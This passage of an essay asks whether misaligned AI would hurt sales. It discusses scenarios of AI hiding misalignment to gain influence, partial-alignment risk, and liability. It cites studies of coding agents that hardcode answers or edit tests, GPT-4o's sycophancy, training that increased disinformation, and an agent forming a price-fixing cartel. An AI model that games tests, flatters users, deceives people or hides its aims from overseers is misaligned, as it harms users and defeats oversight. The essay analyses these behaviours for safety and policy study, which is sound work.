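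In the other ending of AI 2027, the committee votes differently, which leads outside researchers to join the project and developers to switch to a design that keeps the AI's written reasoning. This lets them catch misalignment as it emerges. Neither ending is evidence of how often a committee would vote either way, but the scenario shows that a company could be selling excellent products while its own researchers had serious reasons to distrust the model behind its next generation of products.

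### Customers who know about the danger

Customers may buy an AI system even if they know it is dangerous. Katja Grace explains why in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts. In her example, someone who needs legal help can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The client thinks that the AI lawyer has bad motives, and that humanity gradually loses control as money flows to such systems. The client cares about that, but hiring the AI lawyer for one case saves $9,900 and adds very little to the loss of control.

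Some invented numbers illustrate how large the gap between private and public interests could be. Suppose 100 million people face this choice, each use of an AI lawyer adds a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, and each person would pay $1 million to avoid a certain catastrophe. Hiring the AI lawyer then costs the client a tenth of a cent in expected harm. Even for a client who would pay $1 billion, the expected harm is only a dollar. But each hiring costs the 100 million people a total of $100,000 in expected harm, about ten times what the client saves. If everyone hires the AI lawyer, together they save $990 billion but accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, which by their own valuation costs them $10 trillion.

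Developers can face the same choice. In Grace's second example, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling it off would badly damage their career. If they would lose a tenth of their career's value to them, stopping would seem worthwhile only if they valued humanity's future at more than ten careers. Grace suggests that somebody could care a lot about humanity and still value its future at less than that.

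People have even less reason to hold back if they expect others to go ahead anyway. Grace thinks such situations would be common if AI really did threaten extinction, partly because the harm might come decades after the decisions that caused it. People also tend to give much less weight to the interests of future strangers than to their own immediate benefit.

Her argument depends on who bears the risk. If the AI lawyer had a 1% chance of betraying its client in a dispute worth $1 million, the expected loss would be $10,000 and the human lawyer would be the better choice. Misalignment can therefore hurt sales if it threatens the buyer and the buyer knows about it, but it may not affect sales at all if it mainly threatens other people.

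Customers who know a product is dangerous might also vote to restrict it while they keep buying it. A driver can buy petrol and support limits on exhaust fumes, because a law would bind other drivers too. Karnofsky makes a similar point about companies, which might not cut pollution voluntarily if doing so delayed their products, but have to under the Clean Air Act. Known danger could therefore lead to both a rich industry and public demand for restraint. Hidden misalignment is worse for restraint, because voters have no specific problem to object to.

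### Why would it behave well for years?

A misaligned AI might behave well at first because doing so could gain it influence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that highly intelligent agents with the wrong objectives would plausibly have reason to seek power over people, because power would help them achieve those objectives. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this might look to a customer. An AI that wants influence will do well in training, because high scores are a good way to get it. After release, it will make itself useful and look as harmless as possible, since seeming nice is the best way to gain influence if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice. It may earn money for its owner and give sensible policy advice so that more people consult it.

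In AI 2027, Agent-4 does most of its work properly partly because it has had a lot of practice at finishing tasks, and partly because people would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful. The AIs in Christiano's 2021 story don't need to be patient, because they want to prevent visible problems until they can control the reports. An AI with a long record of good service could therefore be misaligned in several ways, only some of which involve a plan.

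Developers usually improve a model through many small changes to a version that already works. Christiano recognised that such a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from deception. If so, developers might never produce a model that deceives them over the long term. He found this only partly reassuring, because a model with a slightly wrong idea of its goal could raise its score just as easily by seeking a little more influence as by understanding the goal better. He said he didn't know how often influence-seeking would appear, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

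Karnofsky says his own argument is not "anywhere near watertight". Training an AI on human approval might produce one that does what people would want if they knew everything it knows, in which case its products would sell well because they were good.

### Would smaller failures give it away?

A widely used misaligned AI would have to hide its misalignment across an enormous number of jobs. If it did a million jobs a day and made a revealing mistake in one out of ten million, it would make one every ten days on average. The 44 incidents in METR's review show that people do catch today's agents acting against their users, although the review couldn't include incidents that nobody detected.

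Somebody would also have to recognise the mistake as a sign of misalignment. The researchers in AI 2027 have several suspicious results, and sceptics can explain away every one. Customers who see one strange result among millions of good ones will probably assume it is an ordinary bug.

Misaligned AIs do fail visibly in these scenarios, but the failures come too late or are too easy to dispute to stop AI development. In Karnofsky's scenario, an AI steals a huge sum from a bank after the bank's own AIs have disabled its security system. Many people call for an immediate halt to AI development, but others call the theft an anomaly and insist that their country must stay ahead. By the time investigators understand what one AI did, its developer has replaced it with a much better one.

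Christiano pointed out in 2019 that society may need a clear warning before it pays for expensive precautions, and that it may never see a medium-sized failure if developers are good at stopping small ones. A company that fixes its products quickly keeps its customers and also prevents some of the failures that might have led to restraint.

How easily people could detect a hidden problem depends partly on how developers build the AI. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's models from Agent-3 onwards do much of their thinking in long lists of numbers that people can't read, which lets them reason for longer without writing their thoughts down. AI 2027 says that if such models still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be considerably more hopeful. But a company that gave up unreadable reasoning might also lose some performance, and its customers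 might prefer a rival's product.

Christiano doubted that society would fix problems as competently as it does in his 2021 story. He thought things might become a complete mess much earlier, with widespread fraud and theft by AIs. In that case, customers would discover the misalignment before the systems became good at hiding it, as they must if misaligned AI is to sell badly.

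## The case that partly aligned systems are the worst for restraint

Partial alignment may be more dangerous than none, because a system has to work fairly well before anyone will release it. People who take this view worry most about systems that are good enough to sell but too dangerous to use.

### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes this problem as a dangerous valley, a range of risk in which selling a system is profitable for its developer but harmful to society. The paper, which advises governments and charities that might fund alignment work, warns that a successful project could make a disaster more likely if it leads a developer to release a system it would otherwise have kept back.

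If alignment is very low, even a selfish developer keeps the system off the market, because it would lose more in a catastrophe than it could hope to earn. The system probably wouldn't be much use anyway. If alignment is very high, the developer sells the system and an accident is unlikely. At some level in between, the risk is low enough for the developer to accept but too high for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this risk compensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking more risk.

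The valley exists because the developer and society have different amounts to gain and lose. Suppose that selling a system brings a gain G whether or not a disaster follows, and that a disaster has probability p and causes a loss L. On average, the developer (d) comes out ahead if

p < G_d / L_d

Society as a whole (s) comes out ahead only if

p < G_s / L_s

In an invented example, the developer gains $10 billion by selling and loses $100 billion in a disaster, so it sells if the chance of disaster is below 10%. Society gains $50 billion from the sale and loses $5 trillion in a disaster, so it benefits only if the chance is below 1%.

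| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected profit from selling | Does it sell? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$10 billion | No | Nothing gained or lost |
| 9% | $1 billion | Yes | −$400 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion | Yes | −$200 billion |
| 0.5% | $9.5 billion | Yes | $25 billion |

Alignment work that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% removes three-quarters of the danger, but it leaves society $200 billion worse off on average because the developer now sells the system. The worst level of risk is just under 10%, where the developer barely profits and society's expected loss is almost $450 billion. All the harm comes from the improvement that first makes the system worth selling. Any further improvement helps, and cutting the risk to 0.5% produces an expected net gain of $25 billion.

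The developer starts to oppose a ban on release once the risk is low enough for release to be profitable, which is also when society can no longer rely on the developer to hold back. At 20%, a ban would cost it nothing, because it wasn't going to release the system. At 5%, a ban would cost it $5 billion in expected profit, so it would have reason to spend up to that much on preventing one.

Some products have no such valley, because one appears only if the ratio of society's loss to the developer's loss is larger than the ratio of society's gain to the developer's gain. In the example, society gains five times as much as the developer but loses 50 times as much. If a product mostly benefited people other than its developer and its failures mostly hurt the developer, the developer might hold it back even when society would be better off with it.

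How long a system stays in the valley depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves at a steady rate. If each halving takes six months, sales begin after six months and the risk takes about another 20 months to reach 1%. If each halving takes five years, sales begin after five years and the system then spends almost 17 years in the valley. Hard alignment would give governments longer to act before the first sale, but if they didn't act, the dangerous period would be much longer. If alignment were so hard that the risk never fell below 10%, the system would never go on sale, much as people who expect misaligned AI to sell badly would predict.

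Guest and colleagues suggest that governments require a licence to deploy risky systems, since a regulator would probably apply a limit closer to society's. They also want fewer organisations to be able to take everyone into the valley by acting alone, which they would achieve by restricting access to very large computing clusters and protecting models from theft. But regulators and the public can react to partial success as developers do. People who would have protested against a 20% risk may tolerate 5%. A developer may also face a valley before it sells anything, when it decides whether to start or continue a training run, because a sufficiently capable model could do damage during training.

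### Why a company's loss has a limit

In the example, the developer loses only a fiftieth of what society loses. A company can't pay out more than it has, so beyond some point a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) calls such AI companies "judgment-proof", a legal term. Friedman mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. A company facing damages on that scale has too little reason to prevent them, and its victims go largely uncompensated.

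Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes the same point in a passage that Baker quotes in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026). Ball imagines someone using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such catastrophes if doing so costs them money now. His example involves misuse, but the company's losses would be limited in the same way if the model had acted on its own.

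Baker agrees about the problem but thinks "little incentive" is too vague. Suppose an $800 billion company stops caring about losses beyond $400 billion, because by then it is bankrupt. A one-in-10,000 chance of the $5 trillion attack costs society $500 million on average, but costs the company only $40 million. Baker then assumes that each extra dollar of safety spending does less good than the one before. The company would choose to spend $13.3 million on prevention, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The company's spending is more than a third of the right amount and covers the most effective precautions, but it leaves the expected damage about 12 times higher than it should be.

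In another essay, *2023* (April 2026), Ball says alignment is more like a car's powertrain, the parts that make it move, than its airbags. He needs to trust an AI's judgement before he can let it do much work for him, so he expects markets to reward better alignment. He thinks this makes the technical problem look manageable for the coming years, but warns that nobody knows how well current methods will work on much more capable systems.

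His two arguments are less hopeful when combined, because they imply that commercial pressure could bring a system into the valley of partial alignment without bringing it out. Customers pay for enough alignment that they can hand over their work, but the company has too little reason to pay for protection against disasters that would bankrupt it many times over.

Richer companies have more to lose. By June 2026, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, although that is still less than a fifth of the damage in Ball's example. A poor company could be more reckless. If the developer in the valley example were worth only $20 billion, it could lose no more than that, and it would sell at any risk below 50%. Weak sales might therefore not make AI safer, since a struggling developer may have the least reason to be careful.

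Competition can also make a developer accept more risk. Suppose the same developer would lose $15 billion of business to rivals if it kept its system off the market. Selling would then be worth $25 billion more than holding back, so the developer would sell at any risk below 25%, including the original 20%. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they were coming whether he took part or not.

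Friedman proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company can't. Riskier companies would owe a larger share, and all would have a reason to watch one another. The research institute LawAI describes a way to make a company pay for a catastrophe that it risked but didn't cause. In its example, a misaligned system injures 100 participants in a clinical trial, doing $100,000 of harm to each. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm was $2 billion, so each participant receives an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

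Such a rule would make a company pay while it still could, and companies that expected it would apply a limit closer to society's. But it works only if a smaller accident brings the company to court first, and there would be no earlier lawsuit if the system behaved perfectly until it caused a catastrophe. Judges or juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

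### Solving the problems that leaders can see

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows roughly how risky its system is. Guest and colleagues point out that a developer could enter the valley without realising it. They describe a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded.

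Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving the wrong problems first could make such mistakes more likely. Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. They are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while such a problem looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or hard to understand, so they don't stop a release. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason for delay and brings the release forward, which leaves less time to work on the illegible ones.

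Dai concludes that work on very legible problems may do little to prevent human extinction and could make it more likely. Dai also argues that explaining an illegible problem so well that leaders refuse to go ahead would be almost as good as solving it. Nielsen similarly complains that practical alignment work sped up the race, but Dai's argument would apply to any safety problem that delays a release.

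Suppose the developer with the 10% limit has a system with a 12% chance of disaster from problems its leaders know about and a separate 15% chance from problems they don't. The leaders hold it back. Researchers then cut the known risk to 1%, and the company starts selling a system whose real chance of disaster is about 16%. If the leaders had known this, they would have kept the system off the market for the company's own sake.

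A licensing authority with the same information would make the same kind of mistake. It might require the known risk to be below 1%, but once researchers had reduced that known risk to 0.5%, it would approve a system with a real risk of about 15%. Licensing can correct a company's bad incentives, but not ignorance that the company and its regulator share. Guest and colleagues recommend addressing that ignorance with outside auditors, evidence that could reveal deliberate deception, and ways for developers to change or withdraw a system after release.

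Dai's examples of legible problems are an AI that helps anyone who asks to build a biological weapon and one that openly says it wants to cause human extinction. Dai thinks the problem most likely to delay a release at xAI is "wokeness". If these examples are typical, the problems that delay releases are partly ones that would embarrass a particular company, and they may have little to do with how great the danger is.

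Dai's argument also applies to campaigns for restraint. MIRI, the research group that wants AI development to stop, focuses on the danger that misaligned AI will take over. Dai argues that if somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no further reason to hold AI back, even if other serious problems remained.

Dai acknowledges that Paul Christiano might reply that researchers may have to solve a legible problem before they can solve an illegible one. Aligning current models, for instance, could teach them skills they need to align systems too capable for people to supervise. Dai answers that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. This doesn't remove the objection, because researchers can't skip a necessary step. Dai's argument is strongest for legible problems whose solutions teach researchers nothing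 about the hidden ones.

Other readers doubted that legible problems stop releases. One pointed out that developers haven't halted despite many unsolved problems, and that the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI about a week after a notorious failure of its chatbot, Grok. Another expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even after seeing clear evidence of a 20% chance of catastrophe. If they are right, solving a legible problem would make the released system safer without bringing the release forward much, because the problem wasn't delaying it.

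Dai replied that the argument still holds if "legible" problems are redefined as those likely to delay deployment. This keeps the argument valid but narrows its conclusion. Anyone who objects to work on a particular problem must now first show that the problem is delaying a release, and if very few problems do, the argument counts against very little safety work.

The disagreement also depends on how many hidden problems will stay hidden. One reader suggested that many safety researchers expect these problems to become obvious as AI becomes more capable, so they study them early to have solutions ready when companies want them. Dai is much more pessimistic about some philosophical problems, such as what values an AI should have. Both sides could agree that obvious problems delay releases and still choose to work on different problems.

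Another criticism was that methods such as RLHF make the hidden problems worse. If so, work on legible problems does harm even when it creates no false confidence and doesn't change the release date.

### A climb to Armageddon

Guest and colleagues believe that enough alignment would bring a system safely out of the valley. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, consider the possibility that no amount would. They imagine a climber, four feet up and sure to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. Refusing seems kinder, because the chalk would only let her climb higher before she fell, and that fall might kill her.

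Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. (They count an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

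If all four premises are true, nobody should make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to checklists for aircraft maintenance or sterile surgical instruments, because these precautions don't obviously make the next accident larger. The third premise is most plausible for safety work that helps sell AI, because the sales help pay for more powerful systems.

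The main objection is that failure isn't certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. A constant 10% chance of failure each year makes failure 99.5% likely within 50 years. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only about 19%. Even then, the expected damage falls each year only if the size of a possible disaster less than doubles from one year to the next.

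The philosophers doubt that safety can keep up. Every safety system relies on fallible people and equipment, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power. As safety gets closer to perfect, each improvement also becomes harder, while a powerful system can do great damage without being precise. AI could help with safety too, but even if its protective abilities usually matched its destructive ones, a brief lag could be enough for a disaster.

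These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a failure on the scale of 10,000 deaths is certain. They are more convincing if AI power keeps growing without limit, since even a small annual risk then threatens ever larger losses. If developers stopped at a level they could manage, they would need only enough safety for that level. The argument therefore counts against safety measures that let developers keep increasing AI's power, but not against a limit on that power.

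Small early failures could also help bring about such a limit. Guest and colleagues think that Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make its Bing chatbot less blatantly misaligned in 2023, and that it may have been good for the world that it didn't. The chatbot made many more people aware of the problem without doing much harm, whereas a fix that worked on Bing might not have worked on later systems and could have made people feel too safe. But people may learn too little from a very small failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider the objection that the climber may ignore a minor fall and change her approach only after breaking an ankle. Similarly, an embarrassing chatbot might lead its developer to fix it and release a better one.

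## Which alignment failures do customers notice and punish?

Misalignment hurts sales only if customers notice it, dislike it, and can either do without the product or find a better one. Whether people expect misaligned AI to sell badly depends on whether they think these conditions will usually be met. Anyone who talked to Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 could see that something was wrong with it, but many faults in AI systems are harder to see, and users enjoy some of them.

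### What buyers can judge, and when

Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothing, before they pay. They can judge an experience good, such as wine, only after trying it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Car repairs are a standard example. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new gearbox.

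Buyers who know the trade get better treatment. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

A fault should stop customers from buying if they can see it in advance, or from buying again if they discover it in use. Competition should strengthen this punishment because disappointed customers can go elsewhere. Experiments on experience goods, whose quality buyers learn only through use, support this. According to Dulleck and colleagues, earlier researchers found that markets for these goods worked better when sellers could build a reputation, and better still when sellers had to compete.

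Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment on credence goods with 936 people, who traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a small or a big problem without knowing which. The seller knew, and chose between a cheap treatment that solved only small problems and an expensive one that solved both. The researchers varied whether buyers could choose between sellers, whether they could recognise a seller from earlier rounds, and whether sellers were liable, meaning they had to solve the buyer's problem.

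| Market | Buyers who traded | Buyers with big problems who got the cheap treatment | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, no choice of seller | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| No liability, choice of sellers | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| No liability, choice of sellers whom buyers could recognise | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Liability, choice of sellers | 99% | Not possible | 92% |

Competition lowered prices and attracted more buyers, but it didn't make the sellers more honest. Buyers did react to bad treatment. In the markets without liability or choice, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a seller solved their problem, compared with 32% after a seller failed to. But a buyer with a small problem was satisfied with the cheap treatment, even from a seller who gave it to everyone. Similarly, a customer who mostly gives an AI easy jobs may be happy with a model that cheats on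 hard ones.

The buyers in this experiment at least found out when a treatment had failed. Someone who buys an AI with hidden misalignment may never find out, so competition should discipline its developer even less. Liability might help, but the experiment enforced it perfectly, while a real customer has to discover the fault and prove it in court.

AI agents that buy on people's behalf may fail to spot dishonest sellers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both buyers and sellers. Over 16 rounds, most of the AI buyers learned to trade, but they chose sellers mainly by price and didn't work out when a seller had a reason to cheat. AI sellers with no special instructions kept cheating them. Telling the sellers to care about fairness or about everyone's total earnings removed most of the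 fraud. In this market, giving sellers those instructions protected buyers much more than letting buyers choose among sellers did.

### Harm to other people, and faults that buyers enjoy

A buyer may also see a fault and have no reason to mind it, because somebody else suffers. Katja Grace's cheap AI lawyer is one example. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) mentions, in a discussion of credence goods, that car makers have falsified data on exhaust emissions. The owners breathed only a little of the extra pollution, and their cars still drove well.

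Flattery is different again, because it harms the user, who may still think the flattering answer is better than an honest one. The following table gives the expected market response to different kinds of misbehaviour if customers care only about their own results.

| Behaviour | What the customer sees | Likely effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring simple instructions | A bad product, even in a free trial | Customers don't buy |
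| Inventing facts or deleting files | A bad result after use | Customers leave, if a rival is better |
| Writing code that passes its tests but works badly | Success, perhaps followed by trouble months later | Small or delayed |
| Flattering the user | A pleasant and convincing answer | Sales rise |
| Lying to the customer's suppliers | Higher profits | Sales rise, unless the customer fears the law |
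| Waiting for a chance to seize power | Good work | Sales rise because the work is good |

These effects depend on the customer. A programmer may notice at once that an AI has faked a test result, while someone who can't program has to trust the result. As AI companies sell to more people who couldn't do the work themselves, more of their products become credence goods.

Suppose that fixing a fault costs a developer c per customer and lowers the chance of losing each customer by d. A customer who stays is worth V, and the fix also avoids legal penalties that average L per customer. The developer gains from the fix if

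dV + L > c

In an invented example, a customer is worth $100 and the fix costs $2 per customer. If the fault would drive away 10% of customers, fixing it saves $10 per customer, so the fix is worthwhile. If nobody notices the fault, d is zero and the fix pays only if the penalties exceed $2. If customers enjoy the fault and the fix would drive 3% of them away, d is negative and the penalties have to exceed $5. When the penalties are too small, a developer may still fix the fault out of conscience or fear of a catastrophe, but it would be acting against its commercial interest.

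### Coding models that cheat on tests

Programming should be one of the easiest places for customers to catch misaligned AI, because they can run the program and see whether it works. Developers often give a model automatic tests and train or instruct it to make the code pass. If a test checks whether a program can add 2 and 3, a program that always prints 5 will pass. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's behaviour and risks, calls such tricks reward hacking. According to the card, as quoted in Taucher (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote the expected answers straight into its program or changed the tests when it got stuck.

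Users complained about dishonest models from other companies too. In *Claude 4 You*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's o3 "the lying liar". Complaints like this come mostly from heavy users, and they don't show how many customers stopped paying.

Developers have since reduced the cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

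| Impossible task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, no special instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The percentages measure how often each model cheated. Telling Opus 4.6 not to cheat seems to have made it cheat more on the graphical tasks, while a similar instruction worked well on Mythos Preview. A customer who can stop most of the cheating with one sentence has less reason to look for another product. But Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the impossible coding tasks after being told not to. Ordinary customers presumably assign fewer impossible tasks, so they would see less cheating than this.

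Commercial pressure probably contributed to the improvement, since a company that sells coding tools loses business if the code they write doesn't work. But customers weren't the only reason, because Anthropic also studies reward hacking for what it might mean for more dangerous systems.

Cheating is harder to notice in larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a data reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system core of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests used several features together, as a real user would, but required only what the instructions had mentioned. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it could combine two tables and group the results, while a hidden test would require it to do both at once.

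The researchers measured how much better each agent did on the visible tests:

Gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between its pass rates on visible and hidden tests was often large. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for improvements. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine-tenths of runs didn't exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning an agent passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

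Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may be lack of ability. An agent might honestly try to build a database and fail to make the parts work together. The gap was also smaller in more capable models, as one would expect if lack of ability caused much of it. Other cases were plainly cheating. One agent, asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test cases.

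Customers will eventually discover many of these failures when they use the program. By then, they may have paid for months of work and built other things on top of it. Switching to another model may not solve the problem either, since every model in the study had a gap. For many, the sensible response would be to buy a more capable model and test it more thoroughly, which wouldn't reduce the AI industry's revenue.

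Better tests can help customers find cheating sooner. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents short programming problems that they could easily cheat on, for instance by editing the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code both cheated explicitly, and Google's Gemini CLI also behaved in misaligned ways. An AI model that judged the agents' work was very good at spotting the clear cases, and hidden tests added little. But on the much longer programs in SpecBench, hidden tests revealed failures that the visible ones had missed completely. Customers can therefore detect some hidden failures, but they have to know what to look for.

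Customers may also have to keep checking for alignment failures. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that on hard tasks, nearly every model tested looked for the answer elsewhere instead of working it out. As models become more capable, people find it harder to oversee them.

### Flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

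OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. In a trial before release, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Most of the automatic tests also looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model.

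Users soon noticed after the full release that GPT-4o's praise was excessive, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). Simon Willison (2025), in *30th April 2025*, called it a big story and said several journalists had contacted him about it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the old version on the Monday.

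OpenAI made this correction within days, prompted by early feedback and its own judgement rather than by lost sales, which it could not yet have known much about. Users in the trial had liked the update. If the flattery had been a little more subtle, the company might have kept it. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users in a trial like the model.

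In August 2025, some users protested when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company restored it for paying customers within days. These users weren't asking for the April update, which had been gone for months. Some may have missed GPT-4o's warmth, and others may have relied on the model for work. But the episode shows that customers can pressure a developer to keep a model that critics consider too flattering.

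Milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models told the posters they weren't at fault in 51% of these cases.

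The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering AI answer or one that agreed with the human consensus that they were in the wrong. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had set up either to flatter people or not to.

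| Effect of flattery | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How good people thought the answers were | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| How right they thought they were | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

In both experiments, people also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers asked about intentions and didn't track what participants later did. Personal advice is close to a credence good. Someone who loses a friend after taking an AI's advice might eventually trust it less, but only if they realised the advice was bad, and they would never see how the friendship would have gone with better advice.

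People can disagree about whether flattery is always misalignment. A flattering model gives users what they want if they came for comfort, but not if they came for an honest opinion. Users may give the answer a thumbs-up in either case, so a developer that trains on these ratings can't tell the two cases apart. OpenAI's guidelines discourage flattery, so its model in April 2025 was at least departing from what the company had said it wanted.

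### Training a model to win customers

Companies can train a model directly on whether it wins business. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tried this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote product advertisements, campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real descriptions or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

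1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or event.
2. Twenty imaginary customers, voters or readers, all played by another AI, give their opinions and choose one.
3. The researchers train the model to write more like the winner. In a second version of the method, they also train it to predict what the audience thought.
4. Another AI checks the new model's messages for false claims and other harmful content.

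The trained models usually won more often and usually behaved worse. The clearest case was social media posts, where the trained Qwen model won 57.5% of contests against the untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave a figure of at least 78. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, so the training partly overcame that instruction.

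The sales results are much weaker than they first appear. El and Zou summarise them as a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version of Llama with the 14% rise won 55.9% of its contests, and its rate of misleading advertisements rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The researchers checked the advertisements three times, and twice the rate was identical before and after training.

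Deception can't explain most of Llama's extra sales either. Even if customers had chosen every misleading advertisement, those advertisements would have added only about 1.3 points to Llama's success rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Llama must have improved mainly by writing more attractive advertisements that the checks didn't flag. Qwen made misleading claims more often after training, but its sales barely rose.

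Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Misleading advertising and populist campaign messages still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

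The study includes one check against real people. Participants compared product descriptions by Llama before and after training, and preferred the new version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it at a similar rate, so they were a good guide to first impressions. But neither group used the products. One advertisement described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. A real buyer might feel the case, return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou recognise that real users could punish invented facts in ways that their simulation didn't allow.

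In this experiment, the model's customer is the company using it, and the people who read the advertisements are outsiders. If deception raises sales, the company may be happy with the model until a regulator or an angry buyer complains. American consumer law already forbids deceptive selling, so the company faces some risk, but with a misleading social media post there may be no purchase to refund.

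### Dishonesty that makes money

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has found bolder misconduct. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and dealing with problems such as late deliveries. Each model's score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, called Arena, several agents run competing machines in the same place.

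Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. In Arena, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.

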